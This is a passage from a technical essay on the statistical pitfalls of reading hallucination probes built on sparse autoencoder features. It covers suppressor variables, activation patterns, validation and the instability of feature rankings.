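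*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) describes a medical example. A physiological marker indicates a disease, but its normal level differs between men and women. The disease is equally common in both. A model that is given the patient's sex can subtract the right baseline and diagnose more accurately. A clinician who saw that sex had a large weight might wrongly conclude that it affects the risk of the disease.

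Article length could play the same role in a feature table, since maximum pooling makes many features rise with length. Suppose the pooled "financial figures" feature depends on an article's length and its density of figures, while a second feature tracks only length. If the density of figures leads to hallucination and length doesn't, the best probe subtracts the second feature from the first. The second feature's large negative coefficient might then look like evidence that it protects against hallucination.

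VIP doesn't solve this problem. If $s$ and $d$ have equal variance, a two-component PLS probe predicts $s$ perfectly and gives both features a VIP of 1. The selectivity ratio distinguishes them, with values of 1 and 0.

A suppressor can even receive the largest weight. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, two channels have correlated noise, but only the first channel's average differs between two experimental conditions. The first channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the condition, and the second has 0.04. The best combination of the two reaches 0.92 and gives the second channel twice the weight of the first.

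These examples are extreme, because the suppressor measures the distractor almost perfectly. Suppose instead that $x_2 = d + e$, where $s$ and $d$ have variance 1 and the noise $e$ has variance $v$. The best coefficients are then

$$\beta_1 = \frac{1+v}{1+2v}, \qquad \beta_2 = \frac{-1}{1+2v} .$$

At $v = 1$ the coefficients are 0.67 and −0.33, and at $v = 4$ they are 0.56 and −0.11. So a single feature ranks high as a suppressor only if it measures a strong distractor cleanly, which may not happen often. However, a probe with thousands of features can cancel length by combining many noisy measurements of it, each with a small coefficient. Researchers can look for strong suppressors by calculating the correlation between each top-ranked feature and the hallucination score. A feature with a large coefficient but almost no correlation with the score is probably a strong suppressor.

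### Turning weights into patterns

Haufe and his co-authors also propose a remedy. They call a probe a backward model, because it calculates the outcome from the measurements. A forward model goes the other way and describes the measurements in terms of the outcome. For a single prediction $\hat{y}$, with everything centred, it is

$$x = a\,\hat{y} + \varepsilon ,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is whatever part of the features is uncorrelated with the prediction. The vector $a$ is the activation pattern. Its entry for feature $j$ is the amount by which that feature tends to rise when the prediction rises by one unit. Haufe and colleagues prove that every linear backward model has exactly one matching forward model. If $W$ contains the weights, $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the features and $\Sigma_{\hat{s}}$ that of the predicted quantities, the patterns are

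$$A = \Sigma_x W \Sigma_{\hat{s}}^{-1}, \qquad \text{or, for one prediction,} \qquad a_j = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_j, \hat{y})}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat{y})} .$$

In the first example the prediction is $s$, so the weights of 1 and −1 become a pattern of 1 and 0. In the second, the suppressor had twice the weight of the informative channel, but its entry in the pattern is also 0.

The researchers tested the conversion on 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels, where they knew which channels contained the signal. The patterns it produced had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 with the true patterns. The raw weights of an unpenalised classifier had a correlation of only 0.44, which rose to 0.65 with an L1 penalty and 0.76 with an L2 penalty. Keeping only a few features therefore doesn't replace the conversion, because a sparse probe may still need a suppressor to predict well.

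Chemometrics already has measures that match or closely resemble activation patterns. In Wold's version of PLS, the loadings are exactly the activation patterns of the components, since both come from regressing each feature on the component values. Chemists who preferred loadings to weights were therefore interpreting a forward model. The selectivity ratio is similar to an activation pattern, but it uses the correlation between a feature and the prediction instead of the covariance.

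A pattern is only as reliable as the prediction it is computed from. In the example with $s$ and $d$, a PLS probe with only one component can't subtract the distractor, so it predicts $(s+d)/2$. Its pattern is 2 for the first feature and 1 for the suppressor, so the suppressor looks half as important as the feature with the signal. Haufe and colleagues suggest using a predictor's accuracy to judge whether its pattern is worth interpreting. The Gemma probe has an $R^2$ of 0.271, so its pattern could include a lot that is unrelated to hallucination.

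The conversion also adds less information than one might expect. For ordinary least squares, the pattern is proportional to the features' covariances with the outcome, which can be calculated without fitting a probe. In the simulations, these covariances recovered the signal about as well as the patterns did.

Collinearity also remains a problem. With two PLS components, the pattern values for the legal and sentence features are 1 and 0.9 in all three causal arrangements, including the one where neither feature has any effect. Haufe et al. acknowledge that patterns can't separate correlated processes.

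A pattern measures association, so it can mislead about the language model in either direction. If the probe subtracts a length feature that Gemma ignores, the pattern's value of 0 happens to match the feature's effect. But suppose Gemma's later layers compute $x_1 - x_2$ themselves, and the hallucination score depends on the result. The length feature is still uncorrelated with the score, and its entry in the pattern is still 0, but raising it by one unit would lower the score by one. Here the raw weights describe the model correctly and the pattern misses a cause. The feature table is identical in both cases.

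### Attribution methods and suppressors

Researchers often explain a predictor with an attribution method, which divides the credit for its predictions among the inputs. Many of these methods give credit to suppressors, as reading off coefficients does.

For their benchmark, Wilming and colleagues generated 100 datasets, each with 1,000 images of 64 pixels. A signal on the left side of the image indicated the class. A distractor overlapped with it in the upper left corner and also appeared alone in the upper right. They trained linear classifiers and used AUC to measure how well each method ranked the pixels related to the class above the others.

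- LIME, which fits a simple model around one example, levelled off at about 60 per cent. Permutation importance, which measures how much worse the predictions get when somebody shuffles one feature, did no better.
- SHAP, which divides credit by a rule from game theory, did moderately well.
- Activation patterns came close to 100 per cent when the signal was strong. So did FIRM, which for data like these is a rescaled version of the pattern.

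In one example dataset, permutation importance was higher for the corner with only the distractor than for the corner with only the signal.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derive formulas that explain such results. They use two features with correlated noise. Only the first differs between the classes, and the second is the suppressor. With a noise correlation of 0.8 and noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5, the best classifier has weights of 0.70 and −0.71, so the suppressor's weight is slightly larger in magnitude. Permutation importance is 1.91 for the informative feature and 0.51 for the suppressor. LIME, integrated gradients, counterfactual explanations and SHAP also assign importance to the suppressor, even in a version of SHAP that accounts for correlations between features. The activation pattern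 and FIRM assign it exactly zero importance.

Both studies treat a feature as important only if it is statistically related to the outcome, and this definition favours patterns. Shuffling a suppressor does make the classifier worse, so permutation importance is useful for finding out what a probe relies on. Patterns are useful for finding out which features go along with hallucination. Neither method measures what changing a feature does inside the language model.

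All these examples are linear. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extend patterns to non-linear predictors with a method called PatternLocal. It approximates the predictor by a linear model around one example, then converts that model's weights into a pattern using nearby training data. Their demonstration has three features,

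$$x_1 = s_1 + d, \qquad x_2 = s_2 - d, \qquad x_3 = d ,$$

and the outcome depends only on whether $s_1$ and $s_2$ have the same sign. LIME and SHAP gave the suppressor $x_3$ substantial credit, while PatternLocal gave it almost none. The example is also a warning about simple correlations. None of the three features has any correlation with the outcome on its own, so checking features one at a time would miss the two that carry the signal.

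PatternLocal also did well on most of a benchmark of artificial images. The exception was a task in which shapes moved and rotated against correlated noise. There it did no better, and sometimes worse, than simple edge detectors that don't use the predictor. It also needs enough representative data near each example, which would be hard to find with 1,006 articles and 16,384 features.

### The cage of covariance

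Chemists have studied a related problem in which a model predicts one substance from measurements of others that accompany it. Eskildsen, Næs and colleagues (2021) show in *Cage of covariance in calibration modeling* how this can make an accurate model useless for its intended purpose.

One study used infrared spectra of milk from 890 cows and laboratory measurements of 12 fatty acids. Individual fatty acids absorb infrared light in almost the same way, so they are very hard to distinguish in a milk spectrum. But total fat is easy to measure, and fatter milk contains more of most fatty acids. Partial least squares (PLS) models could therefore predict the individual acids reasonably well mostly by measuring total fat.

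Suppose a breeding programme wants cows whose milk has a higher ratio of the fatty acid C14:0 to another, C6:0. Laboratory measurements found a high ratio in three milk samples, among others. None of the three had an unusually high ratio in the PLS predictions, and one had a predicted ratio below average.

In a simplified version, let $F$ be total fat, and let the two acids be $aF + e_1$ and $bF + e_2$, where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the differences between cows that the breeder cares about. If the spectrum only measures $F$, the best predictions are $aF$ and $bF$, whose ratio is $a/b$ for every cow. The predictions can therefore be accurate on average and still contain no information about how the ratio differs between cows. Their ratio also stays at $a/b$ if the relation between the acids changes in future samples, which is the "cage" of the title.

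A hallucination probe could have a similar problem. If the articles that Gemma summarises badly are mostly contracts, the probe may simply detect contracts. An alarm built on it would work as long as this relation lasted. If Google then improved Gemma's summaries of contracts, a probe that still detected contracts would keep flagging them. It would also be little help in finding which contracts Gemma summarises badly.

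Eskildsen and colleagues recommend comparing the correlations among the predicted outcomes with the correlations among the measured ones. If the predictions are more strongly correlated, the models probably use the same information. The predictions were more strongly correlated for the fatty acids in milk, salmon and pork. They confirmed this with a singular value decomposition, which finds the main directions of variation in a table. The first direction accounted for a substantially larger share of the variation in the predicted fatty acids than in the measured ones.

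For contrast, they predicted total fat, protein and lactose, which have distinct infrared signals. The correlations among these predictions were about the same as among the reference values. This was an easy test, though, because the reference values came from the same kind of spectra, with some noise added.

To try the diagnostic on Gemma, researchers would need other measurements of each article, such as its length, its share of legal words and its number of figures. They could then fit a separate probe for each measurement from the same feature table. If measured hallucination and length correlated at 0.4 but the probes' predictions of them correlated at 0.9, the hallucination probe would largely be predicting length.

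A smaller gap would be harder to interpret, because predictions leave out some of the random error in the measurements. If half the variance in an automatic judge's scores is random error, their correlation with length is only about 71 per cent of what it would be without that error. The predictions could then be more strongly correlated with length than the measured scores are, even without a cage. According to Eskildsen and colleagues, using too few components can create a cage, and using too many can hide one by adding noise to the predictions.

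Fitting all the outcomes together in one PLS model didn't solve the problem for the fatty acids, and the paper notes that the problem also arises with only one outcome. *Diagnosing indirect relationships in multivariate calibration models* (2021) tests another diagnostic, based on projections, in a case where the indirect route is known. It uses 20 solutions in which the amounts of fructose and riboflavin vary together. Riboflavin absorbs visible light strongly and fructose doesn't absorb it, so any prediction of fructose from visible light must come entirely through riboflavin. Nobody has such a reference case for Gemma's features, but researchers can create one by designing articles that break the usual correlations.

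### Combining encoding and decoding

In *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015) work out which causal conclusions do follow from this kind of data under certain assumptions. In neuroscience, an encoding model predicts brain activity from an experimental condition, and a decoding model predicts the condition from brain activity. A probe is a decoding model.

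A feature is relevant for encoding if it is related to the condition on its own. It is relevant for decoding if it improves the prediction when all the other features are already available. For a feature $x_i$ and a condition $C$, these mean

$$x_i \not\perp C \qquad \text{and} \qquad x_i \not\perp C \mid \text{all other features},$$

where $\not\perp$ stands for "is not independent of".

The conclusions also depend on whether the condition comes before or after the features. If the condition is a stimulus that researchers assign at random, any causal effect between the two runs from the stimulus to the features. If the condition is a later response, the features may have caused it, or something else may have caused both. Hallucination is a later response, because the probe uses activations from before Gemma starts writing.

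| Relevant for encoding | Relevant for decoding | If the condition is a random stimulus, the feature is | If the condition is a later response, the feature is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | An effect of it | Possibly a cause |
| Yes | No | An indirect effect of it | Not a direct cause |
| No | Yes | Not an effect, but useful context | Not a cause, but useful context |
| No | No | Neither an effect nor context | Neither a cause nor context |

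"Direct" here means not acting through any other feature in the table. In either setting, we can't draw conclusions about a particular feature from its relevance for decoding, and so from a probe's ranking, without the encoding results.

The legal feature is relevant for both encoding and decoding, so it may or may not be a cause of hallucination, as in the first two causal arrangements. The sentence feature adds nothing once the legal feature is known, so it is relevant only for encoding and isn't a direct cause in any of the three arrangements. A suppressor is relevant only for decoding and belongs in the third row.

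The rules are more useful for stimuli. Weichwald and colleagues analysed the brain activity of 17 volunteers while a screen instructed them to rest or to plan an arm movement. A slow rhythm changed with the instruction in all six brain sources they examined. Only two of these sources, in the sensorimotor and visual areas, improved decoding of the instruction when the other sources were also available. The researchers concluded that the instruction affected at least one of these two directly, and the other four only indirectly.

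Experiments on language models can support similar claims. When researchers scramble a text at random and more features become active, the scrambling caused the change. But the driver claim is about how features affect the output, and this experiment shows only how the input affects the features.

Applying the rules to the Gemma table would be difficult. The table has far more features than articles, so the other columns can usually reproduce any one feature, and removing it wouldn't worsen the best linear fit. Every feature would then appear irrelevant for decoding. Clustering the features first would make the test possible, but Weichwald and colleagues warn that reducing the number of variables can discard causally relevant information. Failing to find a relation also doesn't show that a feature is irrelevant, since a larger sample might reveal one. Finally, linear methods detect only linear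 relations. That is enough if all the variables are jointly normal, but feature activations are far from normal because most of them are zero.

The rules also assume faithfulness, which means that variables are statistically independent only when the causal structure requires it, never because two effects cancel out. The paper calls this reasonable because exact cancellation is extremely unlikely unless something favours it. In a neural network, training may favour it by rewarding the removal of distractors. If Gemma's later layers subtract a length feature to recover a cleaner signal, that feature will be statistically independent of the hallucination score but useful to the probe. The rules would classify it as context, not a cause, even though editing it would change the score.

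## Validating the prediction and the ranking

Rules for combining encoding and decoding results are useful only if researchers know which features are related to the hallucination score. With 16,384 features and 1,006 articles, many features will appear related to the score by chance, so researchers first need to check that a probe's accuracy isn't also due to chance. They need to check the ranking separately, because the order of the features can change completely while the predictions stay equally good.

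### Cross-validation and the choices it has to include

PLS can fit almost anything. Suppose that $m$ standardised features are pure noise, unrelated to one another and to the scores of $n$ articles. A probe with one component adds up thousands of tiny chance covariances, and its $R^2$ on the articles used to fit it is about

$$\frac{m}{m+n}.$$

For a table the size of Gemma's, that is 0.94. On new articles, the same probe would do slightly worse than guessing the average. *Partial least squares-discriminant analysis (PLS-DA) for classification of high-dimensional (HD) data* (Lee, Liong and Jemain, 2018) reviews 68 studies that used PLS to sort samples into classes. It warns that the method can produce a good-looking model from data with no real relation, and that the risk tends to grow with the number of variables.

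Cross-validation avoids this problem because each probe is tested on articles that were not used to fit it. This protection fails if the held-out articles influence any earlier step, such as standardising the columns, dropping rare features or choosing the number of components. Lee and colleagues note that researchers rarely guard against this when they standardise.

Nested (or double) cross-validation includes these choices in the test:

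1. Set aside a tenth of the articles.
2. Run an ordinary cross-validation on the other nine tenths to choose the number of components, the features to keep and any other settings.
3. Refit the probe on those nine tenths with the chosen settings, and predict the scores of the articles set aside.
4. Repeat until every article has been set aside once.

The resulting accuracy describes the whole procedure, including the choice of settings. The chosen settings may also differ across the ten rounds, which is worth reporting because it shows how weakly the data determine them.

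*On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (Cawley and Talbot, 2010) explains why the accuracy from the inner round of cross-validation shouldn't be reported as the final accuracy. Each cross-validation result has some random error, so the settings with the best result are chosen partly by luck, and that result is likely to overstate their accuracy.

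This matters more when there are more options to choose from. Suresh and his co-authors compared five layers and highlighted the best. With 1,006 articles, an $R^2$ near 0.27 has a standard error of about 0.024. If all five layers were equally good and their errors independent, the highest $R^2$ would overstate that layer's true value by about 0.03 on average. The choice of layer therefore can't explain the Gemma result. Choosing ten features out of 16,384 can bias a result much more.

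### Ten good predictors made of noise

Suppose that all 16,384 features are independent noise. Each one's correlation with the score over 1,006 articles is then approximately normal, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{1005}$, or 0.032. Among so many features, the largest is usually a little over four standard deviations from zero:

$$4.1 \times 0.032 \approx 0.13 .$$

A significance test that ignored the search would give this feature a p-value of about 0.00004.

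The squared correlations of the ten best features add up to about 0.13. A regression on all ten has a slightly lower $R^2$, about 0.12, because features chosen for their correlation with the same scores also correlate a little with one another. The result depends on how the researcher tests these features:

| Procedure | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Choose the ten and fit the regression on all the articles, then test on the same articles | 0.12 |
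| Choose the ten on all the articles, then cross-validate only the regression | 0.10 |
| Repeat the choice inside every training fold | About −0.1 |

In the middle row, the held-out articles were used to choose the features before the split, so they are not an independent test. This row is the dangerous one because a reader who sees "cross-validated" will probably trust the result.

This error doesn't affect the Gemma probe's $R^2$ of 0.271, because that probe used all the features and the researchers ranked them afterwards. The error would arise if someone chose the ten features with the highest VIP, fitted a smaller probe to the same articles, and presented its accuracy as evidence that these ten predict hallucination on their own.

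### Splitting by source and shuffling the scores

Random folds can also overstate how well a probe predicts articles from new groups. Suppose a dataset contains articles from 20 publishers, differences between publishers account for a quarter of the variation in hallucination scores, and nothing else is predictable. A probe could learn to recognise each publisher's style and reach an $R^2$ of nearly 0.25, because every publisher appears in both the training and the test articles. If all of a publisher's articles go into the same fold, the $R^2$ falls to about zero or below. The higher figure is a fair estimate for more articles from the same 20 publishers, but not for articles from other publishers. Several reports of one event, or several versions of one article, also belong in the same fold.

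A permutation test asks whether a probe's accuracy could be luck. The researcher shuffles the hallucination scores among the articles, which breaks any relation with the features but keeps the correlations between the features. Then the researcher repeats the entire procedure, including every choice of settings, and records the accuracy. If $b$ of $B$ shuffled runs do at least as well as the real one, the p-value is

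$$p = \frac{1+b}{1+B}.$$

Lee and colleagues consider the test essential for PLS classification, but very few of the studies they reviewed had used it. *Assessing the statistical validity of proteomics based biomarkers* combines permutation tests with single and double cross-validation, as a statistical check that a candidate biomarker should pass before biochemical testing. The paper applies these methods to blood serum from healthy people and from patients with Gaucher disease, an inherited metabolic disorder. In double cross-validation, the model correctly identified 89 per cent of the patients (its sensitivity).

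A permutation test is easy to pass. Shuffling the scores also breaks their relation to article length, so a probe that only detects long articles will pass. A stricter test shuffles scores only among articles of similar length, or from the same publisher. To pass it, the probe has to predict differences that length or publisher can't explain.

The researcher can also use the shuffled runs to check the ranking, by recording the highest VIP in each run. These values show how large a VIP can get when no feature predicts anything. In the noise example, the highest VIP in a one-component probe is typically about 4, so a feature with a VIP of 2 is unremarkable, although it easily passes the rule of one.

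### A test set from new conditions

Esbensen and Geladi (2010), in *Principles of Proper Validation*, go further and reject cross-validation altogether, accepting only testing on a second dataset. They call cross-validation a "sub-optimal simulation" of a real test because it reuses a single dataset and so leaves out whatever would vary in a new round of data collection. For a chemist, this could be a new harvest or a different way of drawing the samples.

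*Small sample bias and selection bias effects in multivariate calibration* (Sundberg, 2005) gives an example of an error that cross-validation can't find. The data came from 344 slaughtered pigs. Eleven quick measurements, such as the thickness of fat at fixed points, predicted the percentage of lean meat, which the Danish Meat Research Institute had determined by dissection. Sundberg split the pigs at random into two halves, fitted PLS to a sample from one half, tested it on the other, and repeated this 400 times.

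In some runs, Sundberg took the sample only from the leanest and fattest pigs. Differences between the predictions were then about 25 per cent too large, even though a wide spread of outcomes makes a linear relation easier to estimate. On the half kept for testing, a regression of the true percentages on the predicted ones had a slope of only about 0.8, when it should have been 1. Cross-validation within the samples did not reveal the problem, because the slope there was about 1.

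Researchers could easily make this mistake with hallucination, because a dataset of clearly faithful and clearly hallucinated summaries, without the doubtful ones in the middle, looks clean and balanced. A probe fitted to it would probably exaggerate differences between ordinary articles, and a test set chosen in the same way would not reveal the problem. Sundberg thinks a sample that lacks some kind of variation entirely is often a more serious problem. For example, a probe fitted only to news stories can't learn how tables of figures affect the score.

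Rejecting cross-validation completely seems too strict for small datasets. Holding out a random fifth of 1,006 articles would leave about 200 for testing and raise the standard error of the $R^2$ from 0.024 to about 0.05. The test articles would also come from the same collection as the others, so this split wouldn't test the probe under new conditions. Lee and colleagues recommend cross-validation for small datasets and separate test sets for large ones. A reasonable compromise is to make all the choices by nested cross-validation, then test the finished probe once on newly collected articles.

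For Gemma, "new conditions" could mean other publishers, a reworded instruction, or a different automatic judge from HHEM-2.1. Changing the judge would be particularly informative, because a sharp drop in accuracy might mean the probe had learned which articles' summaries HHEM-2.1 gives overly low scores, rather than which articles Gemma summarises badly.

### Baselines that name no concepts

An accurate prediction supports a claim about named features only if those features predict better than a simpler baseline. Article length is the most obvious baseline for a table built by maximum pooling, but several others are useful.

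A dense probe predicts the score from the coordinates of the activation vector, without an autoencoder. Every feature is a function of that vector, so the features can't contain information about the score that the vector lacks. If the dense probe predicts as well as the features do, the autoencoder may still make the prediction easier to interpret, but the accuracy is no evidence that the autoencoder has found the right concepts.

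Random features test the selection. Researchers can draw ten features at random from the table, matched for how often they are active, fit a probe to them and repeat this many times. In a collinear table, random sets may do nearly as well as the top ten because so many columns carry the same information. (This is a comparison of predictions. The corresponding control for interventions requires editing the model.)

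The simplest baseline is the number of active features, which Suresh and colleagues used to predict the mistakes of CLIP, a vision model that matches images with text. They tested it on 9,000 images, using layer 6. The table adds their results for shuffled images to the earlier comparison. It gives the AUC in per cent and the standard deviation over ten folds.

| Predictor | Natural images | Images with shuffled patches |
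|---|---|---|
| Number of active features | 64.8 ± 1.1 | 61.3 ± 1.6 |
| PLS probe on the pattern of features | 64.5 ± 1.5 | 61.5 ± 1.3 |

Knowing which of the 49,152 features were active gave the PLS probe no measurable advantage over knowing how many were. The probe would still rank the features. If many features have a small positive covariance with the error, the first component is close to a weighted count of active features, and the features that best track the count get the highest weights. Somebody could then label the top ten and describe them as the concepts behind CLIP's mistakes, even though knowing which features were active had not measurably improved the prediction.

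The number of active features may reflect how unusual an input is. In the language model Pythia, shuffling the words of a text raised the average number of active features at layer 9 from about 68 to 149. An explanation such as "the model makes more mistakes on unusual inputs" would fit this result at least as well as one that lists concepts.

Equal accuracy doesn't prove that the two predictors use the same information. With far more features than images, PLS may also have missed something useful in the pattern. A better test would combine the count and the pattern in one probe and measure the gain over the count alone:

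$$\Delta R^2 = R^2_{\text{count and pattern}} - R^2_{\text{count}},$$

with both terms cross-validated. Only this gain could justify crediting particular features. Without such a comparison for Gemma's summaries, we don't know how much of that probe's accuracy depends on which features are active.

### Intervals for coefficients and ranks

Even if a probe passes all these tests, its ranking could still be an accident of the particular articles used. Resampling methods can show how much the ranking would change with different articles.

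The jack-knife reuses the probes from cross-validation. If $\hat\beta_j$ is the coefficient of feature $j$ in the full probe and $\hat\beta_{j(-g)}$ is its coefficient without fold $g$, the estimated variance over $G$ folds is

$$s_j^2 = \frac{G-1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\big(\hat\beta_{j(-g)} - \hat\beta_j\big)^2 .$$

The bootstrap instead draws 1,006 articles from the original 1,006 with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. The researcher refits the probe on this sample, repeats the draw and refit perhaps a thousand times, and takes the middle 95 per cent of each coefficient's values as its interval. If the articles come from a few publishers, the bootstrap should draw whole publishers rather than single articles. Coefficients are better to compare than component weights, because components can change order or sign between resamples.

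These intervals measure how much a coefficient varies, not how close it is to the quantity of interest. In the example with legal vocabulary and long sentences, suppose the two features predict 27 per cent of the variance in the score over 1,006 articles. A one-component PLS probe gives the sentence feature a coefficient of 0.475, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.42 to 0.53. The interval excludes zero, so the feature looks clearly important, but it adds nothing to the prediction once the legal feature is known. Ordinary least squares gives it a coefficient of 0, with a much wider interval of about −0.23 to 0.23.

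For a list of ten features, resampling the ranks is more useful. The researcher can report the range of ranks for each feature and how often it reaches the top ten. *Assessing the statistical validity of proteomics based biomarkers* uses rank products, which multiply the ranks a variable receives in different rounds of cross-validation. A variable has a low product only if it consistently ranks near the top.

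The cut-off at ten is often arbitrary. In the noise example, the tenth feature has a VIP of about 3.4 and the twentieth about 3.2, so a slightly different set of articles could easily reverse their order. A real table may have a clearer gap after the tenth feature, but Suresh and colleagues don't publish the VIPs needed to check.

### Faithful, stable, complete

Some of this instability is unavoidable. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that no ranking can have three desirable properties at once when features are collinear. They start from a measure $\varphi_j(f)$ of how much a fitted model $f$ relies on feature $j$, and define the properties as follows:

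- A ranking is faithful to $f$ if it puts $j$ above $k$ whenever $\varphi_j(f) > \varphi_k(f)$.
- It is stable if the same ranking applies to every model that the training procedure could produce.
- It is complete if it puts one feature above the other in every pair.

They also assume what they call the Rashomon property, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. For any two features in a collinear group, there are models $f$ and $f'$ that rely on them in opposite orders:

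$$\varphi_j(f) > \varphi_k(f) \quad\text{and}\quad \varphi_k(f') > \varphi_j(f').$$

The proof is by contradiction. A complete ranking must put one of the two features first, say $j$. If the ranking is stable, $j$ also comes first for $f'$. But $f'$ relies more on $k$, so a ranking faithful to $f'$ must put $k$ first. A ranking therefore can't be complete, stable and faithful at once. The researchers checked the theorem in the proof assistant Lean.

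Almost all the substance is in the assumption. Caraker and colleagues show that it holds when two features play the same role in the data and the training procedure has no built-in preference between them. Swapping the features in a fitted model then gives another model with the same expected error and the opposite feature ranking. They also list three exceptions: uncorrelated features, an algorithm that favours some features by design, and a deterministic procedure that produces only one model.

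The size of the gap between two collinear features depends on the method, and the lasso is the extreme case. For gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees one after another, their simplified theory predicts that the favoured feature gets $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times as much importance as the other, or 5.3 times at a correlation of $\rho = 0.9$. In their experiments at that correlation, the ratio was only between 1.3 and 2.5, and they describe the formula as an order-of-magnitude prediction. The problem seems common in practice, since they found unstable rankings in 68 per cent of the 77 public datasets they surveyed.

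### What the theorem means for partial least squares

PLS uses no random numbers, so running it twice on the same feature table gives the same coefficients. The third way out therefore applies, and the ranking of one probe on one table can have all three properties.

That kind of stability shows little more than that the calculation is repeatable. A claim about Gemma should also hold for a new sample of articles. If we count the probes fitted to different samples as the possible models, the theorem applies again. When two features have the same true covariance with the score, their order in a given sample is random, and it differs in about half of all pairs of samples.

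With PLS, however, the difference between the two features is usually small. If their correlation is 0.9 and the other conditions are as before, their coefficients in a one-component probe typically differ by about 3 per cent. Exact duplicates always tie, because they have the same covariance with the score and so get the same weight. Deflation subtracts the same amount from both, so they are still identical for the next component. PLS therefore does not produce a complete ranking when there are duplicates, and a printed top-ten list hides the tie by putting one above the other.

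Adding components weakens this protection. With two components, PLS on two features is the same as least squares, and the typical difference between the coefficients grows to about 0.28. One sample might then give coefficients of 0.67 and 0.39, and the next might give 0.39 and 0.67.

Caraker and colleagues recommend giving up completeness openly. Their method, DASH, trains many models from different random seeds and averages each feature's importance. Features with equal roles then tend towards a tie. If the true gap between two features is $\Delta$ and its standard deviation from model to model is $\sigma$, the number of models they recommend is

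$$M_{\min} = \frac{2.71\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2},$$

which leaves about a 5 per cent chance that the averaged order is wrong. A gap half as large as the noise needs 11 models, and a gap one tenth as large needs 271.

Changing the random seed would not change the PLS results, so the researcher would have to average over bootstrap samples of the articles instead. That average would still depend on the original 1,006 articles, so resampling cannot replace testing on new ones. A tie between two features also does not mean that they have equal effects on Gemma's output, as the legal and sentence features showed.

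### Retraining the dictionary

The features also depend on the random seed that sets an autoencoder's starting weights. Resampling the articles can't measure this variation, because every resample uses the same features.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. They matched each feature in one with a partner in the other and counted it as shared if both its encoder and decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's. The autoencoders for Pythia 160M, with about 32,000 features each, shared 42 per cent of them, while those for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 each, shared 30 per cent. Even with nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others.

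A good label doesn't show that a feature is reproducible, because features without a counterpart in the second autoencoder could still have convincing labels. One feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting where it would be active. The closest feature in the second autoencoder responded to fragments of words and had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it. If a hallucination probe ranked the first feature highest, a researcher using the second autoencoder would have no matching feature to examine.

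Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between the dictionaries of autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty than between those of TopK autoencoders, which keep only the $k$ largest activations. Overlap decreased with dictionary size and increased with training time.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report a somewhat more encouraging result in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, the same number as Gemma's. On average, a feature reappeared in another autoencoder about 75 per cent of the time, though most features reappeared either nearly always or almost never. The higher figure may reflect the smaller dictionary, the different model or the looser matching rule, which compared only decoder directions.

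The unstable features, which almost never reappeared, were active on 0.18 per cent of tokens, compared with 0.44 per cent for the stable ones. Their labels more often described surface details, and 38.9 per cent contained the word "substring", compared with 11.3 per cent of the labels for stable features. The researchers also removed randomly chosen features from the autoencoder's copy of the activations and put the copy into GPT-2. Removing four times as many unstable features as stable ones still did less harm to next-token prediction.

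The difference between these two kinds matters for a list of ten features. If each feature independently had a 75 per cent chance of reappearing, all ten would reappear only about 6 per cent of the time, whereas most or all would probably reappear if all ten belonged to the stable kind. Researchers could test which case applies to Gemma by training a few more autoencoders at layer 11 and repeating the ranking with each.

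Suresh and colleagues trained two sets of autoencoders, with different seeds, on CLIP's activations for images of pure noise and compared the concepts they found. The overlap, as a share of all the concepts found by either autoencoder, was 35 per cent in the first three layers, 14 per cent in layers 5 and 6, and 25 per cent in deeper layers. If both found equally many concepts, about half, a quarter and two fifths of each autoencoder's concepts also appeared in the other. The researchers interpret the dip as further evidence that the model wanders among concepts in its middle layers. But the comparison changed the autoencoder and not CLIP, so the dip could equally mean that autoencoder training was less stable in those layers.

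### Features near the cut-off

Even with a fixed dictionary, a small change in an activation can switch features on or off. Li (2026) studied this in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* using attribution graphs, which estimate how each feature at one layer influences the features at a later one. The estimates come from derivatives, so they describe the effect of a very small change, and they rely on the assumption that the same later features stay active.

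In a TopK autoencoder, that assumption often fails. An autoencoder that keeps the sixteen largest values sets the seventeenth to zero, but a slight increase in that value can make the feature's activation jump from zero to about the level of the sixteenth. Across five public pairs of autoencoders for Pythia models, setting one feature to zero changed which features were active at the next layer in 74 to 89 per cent of cases, and reducing it by a tenth did so in 19 to 25 per cent.

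For one of these pairs, the graph's median error after setting a feature to zero was 0.739, on a scale where 0 is perfect and predicting no change gives 1. The error fell to 0.121 when Li added the predicted changes to every feature's value, including those of inactive features, and selected the largest values again. But this correction made predictions of Pythia's output worse on a task where the model had to choose the verb form that agreed with the subject. The jumps in the features were larger than the changes in the model itself. Li also found that graphs lost much of their content when transferred between autoencoders with different seeds, and that the loss was mostly in features just below the cut-off.

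A feature table from a TopK autoencoder has the same problem. Two articles with nearly identical activations can have quite different rows if several features fall just above the cut-off in one and just below it in the other. Autoencoders that keep every positive value are less affected. Li tested one pair of this kind, in which features that switched on or off accounted for 5 per cent of the squared change in activations, compared with 73 to 84 per cent for the TopK pairs.

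### Ranking groups and subspaces

If the data can't separate two features, researchers can rank them together. For a group $G$ of collinear columns, one option is to add up the squared VIPs:

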